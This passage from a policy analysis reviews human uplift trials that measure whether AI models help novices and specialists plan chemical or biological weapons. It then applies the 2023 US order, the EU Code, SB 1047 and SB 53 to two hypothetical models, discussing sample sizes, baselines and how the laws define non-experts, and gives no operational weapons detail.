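The reasons for leaving out skilled people are less convincing. Gupta and colleagues argue that medium- and high-skill actors can already plan or carry out such attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect. But a comparison group with the same skills would remove that problem. Their better argument is that most company frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who were not a threat before, which a trial of experts cannot show. Such a trial would instead address the harm that people who already have some ability could do with more.

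### Developers' own trials

The earliest trials found little evidence of uplift. According to a summary of past studies by Gupta and colleagues, the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams that planned biological attacks with or without AI models from summer 2023, and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain, which was not significant after correction. An Anthropic trial that year with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

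By 2025, results on planning tasks had changed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with no statistical test. With so few people in each group, the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. The Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

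Laboratory evidence was scarcer. Anthropic ran a hands-on study with eight people and saw no uplift. In a pilot with two groups of five, results favoured the group with AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues count the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory work, published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, among the few earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as pilots with ten or fewer participants, or as short.

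Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The average with the older Opus 4.5 was 5.6, so newer models did not always do better.

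The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial of chemical planning in which seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the comparison group and rates the help as moderate overall. The participants judged that the model had replaced expertise they lacked. Because the comparison group had only three people, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result.

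The card calls this an exercise for non-experts. That fits the broadest definition, which covers anyone without experience of the weapon itself, but Amazon's ceiling would exclude all of these chemists. A company could report a trial of "non-experts" under either definition, and a reader could not tell from the label alone whether the participants were students with one chemistry course or chemists with doctorates.

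In another exercise for Mythos 5, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least in acquisition and production. Close examination found a critical gap in every plan. The smaller uplift at the physical stages is consistent with the laboratory trial, although here the teams estimated the uplift themselves.

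### Evidence on specialists

The three largest recent studies of novices, by Hong and colleagues, Scale and SecureBio, and Amazon, had 737 participants in total. The planning exercises in Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 involved about 26 scientists with PhD-level training, many of them working outside their specialty. The remaining evidence is mostly ratings by expert reviewers. In Gupta and colleagues' list of trials since 2023, the only sizeable groups of experts are the 50 in OpenAI's trial and the 30 in Anthropic's, and both trials tested models from early 2024 or before.

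#### Time saved

The strongest evidence of time saved comes from a defensive exercise in the Mythos 5 card. Six biologists with PhD-level training, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders estimated that the strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average is about 36 times as long as the teams took.

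No team attempted the task without the model, so the 72.5 days is a judgement rather than a measurement. The graders may have imagined a more thorough process than the teams followed. In the September exercise for Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which is also an opinion. Anthropic has said its own protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5, but this was not a controlled trial either.

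#### New ability

The same exercises compared specialists with generalists. In June, three teams included specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. In September, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

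If specialists would have done much better than generalists without the model, and the two groups do equally well with it, then the generalists must have gained more from it.

 

That inference rests on groups of five or six people working on one kind of problem, but it is still the best available sign that a model helps trained people, like the science graduate in the earlier hypothetical, most when they work in a field close to their own. The specialists also finished in 16 hours what the graders thought would take weeks, so the result doesn't show that they gained little.

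Neither exercise tested whether a model increases the maximum harm someone could cause. The closest evidence suggests it does not. Reviewers found both models weak at producing new ideas, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.

#### Catching the model's mistakes

Trained users seem to get more dependable help. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The errors included estimates wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that proved to be guesses. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, the model presented invented numbers as confidently as sourced ones. Users could tell them apart only by recalculating them, which a specialist can do but a student with one chemistry course usually cannot.

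For the same reason, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's performance on scientific tasks matched the user's expertise. A test that uses only novices will therefore miss some of what the model can do. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation for their results, that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

#### Expert ratings

Anthropic also asks experts to rate the uplift they received from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, which means the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

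Such wide disagreement among three chemists shows how much a rating depends on who gives it and what they asked the model to do. The ratings also have no comparison group, so an expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

### What the evidence implies for each reference actor

The trials provide the least evidence about lay people. Amazon's minimum requirements exclude people with no relevant training, except in the nuclear study. The laboratory trial had few participants from outside the sciences, and the computer study had ten. If "non-experts" in Biden's order meant only lay people, almost none of this research would have tested the order's example directly.

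Most of the evidence concerns people with some scientific or technical training. In the computer study, novices with such training scored 77.8% on one coding task with models from mid-2025, against 16.7% with the internet alone. In the laboratory trial, models from the same period made no detectable difference to whether participants finished the core tasks. The order listed design and synthesis as alternatives, so a developer could have met its example through design alone. The EU Code's clause on lowered barriers also covers both, so a signatory that tested only one would miss part of what the clause covers. Trials that compare a new model with an older one, like Anthropic's protocol trial in April, best match the Act's focus on what the most advanced models add.

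SB 1047's ordinary person corresponds roughly to the internet-only group in these trials, but the bill allowed smaller AI models as outside sources and the trials blocked them. The measured gain would have been smaller if the comparison group had used those models. SB 53 rules out every foundation model as a source, so the internet-only group suits it better. But the trials measure what novices manage to do with public information, while SB 53's exclusion depends on whether similar information is public at all.

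Expert-level assistance is the easiest of the standards to show. Amazon's specialists found it for all four kinds of weapon, and models have outscored unaided experts on several tests. Amazon's study found material uplift for only one kind of weapon, so a company that relies on the quality of its model's answers will identify more risks than one that relies on trials with novices. Those risks are catastrophic under SB 53 only if they meet its "materially contribute" requirement, which a rating of the advice cannot show.

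For specialists, the evidence that models help them work faster and more broadly is much stronger than the evidence that models help them make more harmful weapons. A regulator applying the Code's clause on potential impact would have to rely on expert judgement and a few small exercises. A small trial could provide better evidence. The laboratory trial needed a large sample because few people finished, but working time is easier to measure. If the graders' estimate of 72.5 days is even roughly right, a trial using a harmless task, with a dozen specialists working with a model and a dozen without, would be enough to show the difference in working time.

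## Two models judged under each text

Even after a perfect trial, a regulator still has to decide whether the help measured is the kind that a law covers. This section applies all four approaches to the same invented example.

Evaluators test two imaginary models, A and B, on a proxy task, a harmless task that calls for some of the skills needed to make a weapon. Three kinds of people attempt it: a lay person, a biology graduate who has never run an experiment alone, and a specialist with years of laboratory work. Assume for now that the evaluators know the true success rates.

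| Person | Without a model | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Science graduate | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Specialist | 40% | 42% | 60% |

A graduate can learn a great deal from Model A, but a specialist can learn very little. Model B's output is useful only to people who can already do most of the work.

### The 2023 order

Model A's position depends on whether a biology graduate without practical experience is a "non-expert". Two of the four possible meanings of that word include such a graduate. If the graduate counts, the chance of success has quadrupled and risen by 15 percentage points, which is substantial on any measure. If only the lay person counts, the government would have to argue that a rise from 1% to 2% is "substantial", although 98% of lay people would still fail.

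Model B falls outside the order's CBRN example because it gives the lay person no help and the graduate almost none. It could fall within the example if "non-expert" has its widest meaning, which covers everyone without experience of the weapon itself and might include the specialist. The general wording about serious risk could also bring Model B within the definition.

The order's separate testing clause on "non-state actors" might have revealed Model B's effect anyway. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), the clause covered any such testing that companies had done before the government issued its own guidance. Results for specialists could have belonged in a company's report, but only if the company had tested specialists.

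### The EU Code

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Model A fits the clause on lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, whether or not the graduate counts as an expert. A developer could dispute whether the word "significantly" applies, but a gain of 15 points would make that difficult.

Model B is harder to classify. The Code's other clause concerns "the potential impact achieved", but in the figures a specialist succeeds more often at the same task, which does not make each success more harmful. That clause would still apply if the proxy task represents a worse weapon than specialists could usually make before. A regulator could also put Model B under the barriers clause, since a specialist who fails six times in ten still faces a barrier and the clause covers malicious actors of any skill.

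The developer of Model B must assess CBRN risk whichever clause applies, because the Code lists that risk for every signatory, but the developer could choose the wrong scenarios. Suppose Model A is already on the market and qualifies as a safe reference model, which a company may use to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer". If the developer considered only novice attackers and chose its benchmarks to match, it could conclude that Model B is safer than Model A. Had it also considered a skilled team, it would have foreseen a materially different risk and could not have used the comparison to avoid external evaluation.

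### SB 1047

SB 1047's exclusion depends on whether an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information elsewhere, not on any of the success rates. Suppose Model A mostly repeats textbook explanations that anyone can find, while Model B produces new calculations. The exclusion would then protect Model A's developer, despite the graduate's large gain, but not Model B's. If Model A instead drew its explanations from obscure papers and Model B looked up standard tables, the exclusion would protect only Model B's developer.

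A developer could have tested this cheaply by giving members of the public an evening, a search engine and one of the smaller AI models that the bill accepted as sources, then checking whether they found what the developer's own model had supplied. The bill, as the California Legislature passed it, required safety protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check compliance. Such a test could have met that requirement better than a lawyer's opinion of what ordinary people know.

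If the exclusion does not apply, the success rates matter again, because the model must have "materially enabled" the harm. Three-quarters of the graduates who succeed with Model A owe their success to it. The share is exactly half for lay people with Model A and a third for specialists with Model B. A judge who required the model to be the more likely reason for success would accept only the graduate's case, because the lay person's share is not above half. A judge who accepted a smaller contribution could include the specialist's case.

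### SB 53

SB 53 requires findings that the developer's model gives expert-level help and that it is likely enough to contribute materially to a catastrophe for the risk to be "foreseeable and material". The success rates are evidence about the model's contribution but provide little evidence about the quality of its help.

Model A's figures fit two explanations. It may give advice as good as a specialist's, which would help a graduate a lot and a specialist hardly at all. Or it may give the patient, basic guidance of a teaching assistant, which would produce much the same pattern. Having specialists grade its answers blind could distinguish them.

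Model B probably meets the expert-level standard, because its help raises a specialist's success rate by 20 points. The main doubt is whether the gain comes only from taking over routine work. The graduate can't use the help, but that doesn't matter because the definition that AGORA reproduces doesn't specify a recipient.

Both models could then contribute materially to a weapons incident, Model A by helping graduates and Model B by helping specialists. The developer would still have to link the proxy task to an attack on the scale the law requires, and leave out any help that repeats public information.

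### The results compared

| Text | Model A | Model B | What the success rates do not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Within the CBRN example if the graduate is a non-expert; doubtful if only the lay person is | Outside the CBRN example on most meanings; the general words may cover it | Who is a non-expert, and how much is "substantially" |
| EU Code | Fits the barriers clause | May fit the impact clause, or the barriers clause if specialists also face barriers | How harmful each success would be |
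| SB 1047 | Covered for help to graduates, unless the exclusion applies | Doubtful on a strict test of causation, even if the exclusion does not apply | Whether an ordinary person could have found the information |
| SB 53 | Depends on how specialists grade its answers | Probably covered | The quality of the answers and the scale of the harm |

None of the texts ranks the two models by danger, and the success rates alone are not enough to rank them. If every success did equal harm, Model B would add more expected harm only if more than seven specialists made an attempt for every nine graduates who did, even without counting lay people. If a specialist's success did ten times as much harm as anyone else's, about one specialist for every 13 graduates would be enough.

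### A pool that is too skilled or too weak

In practice, evaluators don't know the true success rates, and their choice of participants may obscure them. Suppose the developer of Model A recruits doctoral students with laboratory experience and calls them non-experts. They perform much like the specialist, succeeding 40% of the time without the model and 42% with it, and the developer reports no meaningful uplift. A comparison group that does well without the model suggests that the participants are too skilled.

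If the participants are too weak for the task, nearly everyone in both groups fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lay person's rise from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 2,300 people in each group. About 70 people in each group would be enough to detect the graduates' rise from 5% to 20%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would raise these numbers to about 3,900 and 120. A developer that tests 100 lay people in each group and finds "no significant difference" has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the model causes a rise as small as theirs.

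Planners often can't tell in advance that their participants are too weak for the task. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower in both groups. A pilot with the same kind of participants would catch some of these errors if it were large enough to measure a low success rate.

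If half of the participants are lay people and half are graduates, Model A raises the average from 3% to 11%, but these averages describe neither group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording each participant's background as fully as ethics rules allow, which would let readers separate the groups afterwards. It also says most studies will probably recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

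Familiarity with language models matters because a person can be a novice in biology and an expert with chatbots. The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ranged from science students to expert red-teamers. Gupta and colleagues tried to spread experience with language models evenly across their groups. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the participants typical of the people a law refers to.

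Gupta and colleagues excluded lay people from most of their study on the grounds that lay people could not act on a model's instructions. The same exclusion would remove the lay person from the table in the invented example. The lay person's risk may well be small, but a trial that excludes lay people can't show whether it is.

### A baseline that moves

Suppose that two years later, free AI features in search engines have raised the graduate's success rate without Model A from 5% to 15%. Model A still brings the graduate to 20%, so its measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 5, although neither the model nor its users have become less dangerous. Readers can see that the comparison group has improved between trials if the developer publishes both groups' success rates, but not if it publishes only the difference.

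People in the comparison group may also use AI without permission. If a third of the graduates in that group secretly used Model A, the group's success rate would be 10%, and the measured gain would fall from 15 points to 10. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours and that AI-written material is spreading across the internet. Even in the laboratory trial, which blocked such tools, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

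Finding people who are willing to work without AI is also getting harder. METR (2026) surveyed developers in its study of AI and software productivity, and 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most, so its estimate of AI's benefit is likely too low. Biology trials avoid this bias by assigning the tasks, but they could lose the participants who rely most on AI if those people refuse to join a group without it.

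### A large ratio on a tiny base

The developer of Model A could truthfully report that the model doubles a lay person's chance of success, and a critic could quote the same figure as proof of danger. In a trial with 100 lay people in each group, we would expect about two successes with the model and one without it. By chance alone, the comparison group would do at least as well as the model group in about two out of five such trials.

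It is also confusing that the same gain gives different figures depending on the ratio used. Model B raises specialists' success rate from 40% to 60%, which is a 1.5-fold rise but an odds ratio of 2.25 (the odds go from 4:6 to 6:4). Model A's fourfold rise for graduates is an odds ratio of 4.75. A company could report whichever figure suited it, and someone who read "2.25 times" as a rise in the success rate would expect 90% of specialists to succeed.

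This fault shows up as a multiple reported without the two success rates behind it. A regulator can correct it by asking for the number of people and successes in each group, which are enough to calculate the difference, the ratio and the margin of error. The AI Office has a basis for asking under the EU Code, which requires companies to test with scientific rigour. The Code's examples of how to show this include large enough samples and a measure of statistical power.

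### Exam scores as evidence of expert-level help

Suppose Models A and B both answer 80% of a set of difficult biology questions correctly, more than most specialists do. A developer could call both models expert-level and might be right under SB 53. But the score would not show that one model helps graduates and the other helps specialists, or whether either model's advice is useful in practice.

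Hong and colleagues point out that specialists usually write these questions in technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. In the computer-based study, people who were completely confident in an answer they had reached with a model's help were right only about 45% of the time. A model's own exam score does not measure the effect of users misjudging it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that fluent or long answers can raise scores without any gain in the skill a test is meant to measure. In the computer-based study, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. Some participants also found questions from two of the study's tests posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

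A test that almost every model passes is another warning sign. Amazon's study counted a conversation as technical instruction if a single reply contained a word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and a word from a list of technical terms, such as "gram". Between 96% and 98% of the plans written with the model's help met that standard, but an ordinary cooking recipe would also meet it. The study's specialist ratings were more informative because they had a separate category for help at the level of a doctoral student or teaching assistant, and Model A's status under SB 53 depends on that distinction.

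### Choices open to a drafter

#### Naming the recipient

If the 2023 order had referred to "science graduates without laboratory experience", nobody would have had to argue about whether it covered Model A. Companies also know whom to recruit for testing when a law specifies the recipient. But they may then test only the people the law names. The developer of Model B could truthfully report a gain of one point among graduates and leave out the specialists.

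#### Stating the training assumed

A law could set a minimum and maximum level of training, as Amazon did for its participants, so that a company can't recruit doctoral students and call them novices. It could also state a budget. The imaginary attackers in Amazon's study had $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear case.

Precise definitions make recruitment laborious. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and the team checked every one by hand to get 527 usable participants. The definitions must also differ between kinds of weapon, since a chemistry course is weak evidence of skill in biology. Some people don't fit them. A self-taught hobbyist may have considerable practical skill but no qualifications, which is why Amazon's maximum also covered equivalent professional or recreational experience.

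#### Dating the baseline

A fixed baseline year, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, would keep Model A's uplift from shrinking as search engines improve. It would also rule out comparing a new model only with its predecessor. If a successor to Model A raised the graduate's success rate from 20% to 21%, the gain would be one point over Model A but 16 points over the original baseline. The word "uplift" alone would not rule out the one-point figure, because OpenAI has used the word for changes between model versions, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

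But a baseline set in a fixed year eventually becomes unrealistic. If free tools one day bring every graduate to 20%, a law with an old baseline will still treat Model A as adding 15 points, even though withdrawing it would make nobody safer. The Frontier Model Forum sees this inflexibility as a reason to doubt that a fixed year can work in the long term. A law could require companies to report uplift against both the fixed year and the present, but this would add a third group to each trial and require 50% more participants.

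#### Adding a clause for skilled actors

A separate clause for specialists would cover Model B. One possible wording, from the Forum's list of company thresholds, is Microsoft's "High" level, which applied if a model gave meaningful uplift either to an expert working on a novel threat or to someone with moderate skill working on a known one. The clause should cover a higher chance of success as well as greater harm, to avoid the doubt that the EU Code raises about Model B.

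This clause would probably cost the most to test, because specialists are scarce and detecting Model B's effect on success rates would take about 95 in each group. Amazon's study used 46 technical specialists as graders across all four kinds of weapon. Measuring time saved would be cheaper, but working faster doesn't necessarily make a specialist more dangerous. The clause could also cover much useful software, since drug companies want tools that raise a biologist's success rate from 40% to 60%. A drafter would have to limit it to tasks closely connected to weapons, but some of the same skills are needed to make vaccines.

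#### Combining the choices

A clause that specified all four choices might compare a model with the tools publicly available in January 2025. It would apply if the model raised the chance of completing a weapons-related proxy task by at least ten percentage points, either for a science graduate without laboratory experience or for a practising specialist. Model A would qualify because of its effect on the graduate, and Model B because of its effect on the specialist. A drawback of the cut-off is that the clause would not cover a model that raised the graduate's chance from 5% to 14%, although a thousand attempts by such graduates would produce 90 more successes.
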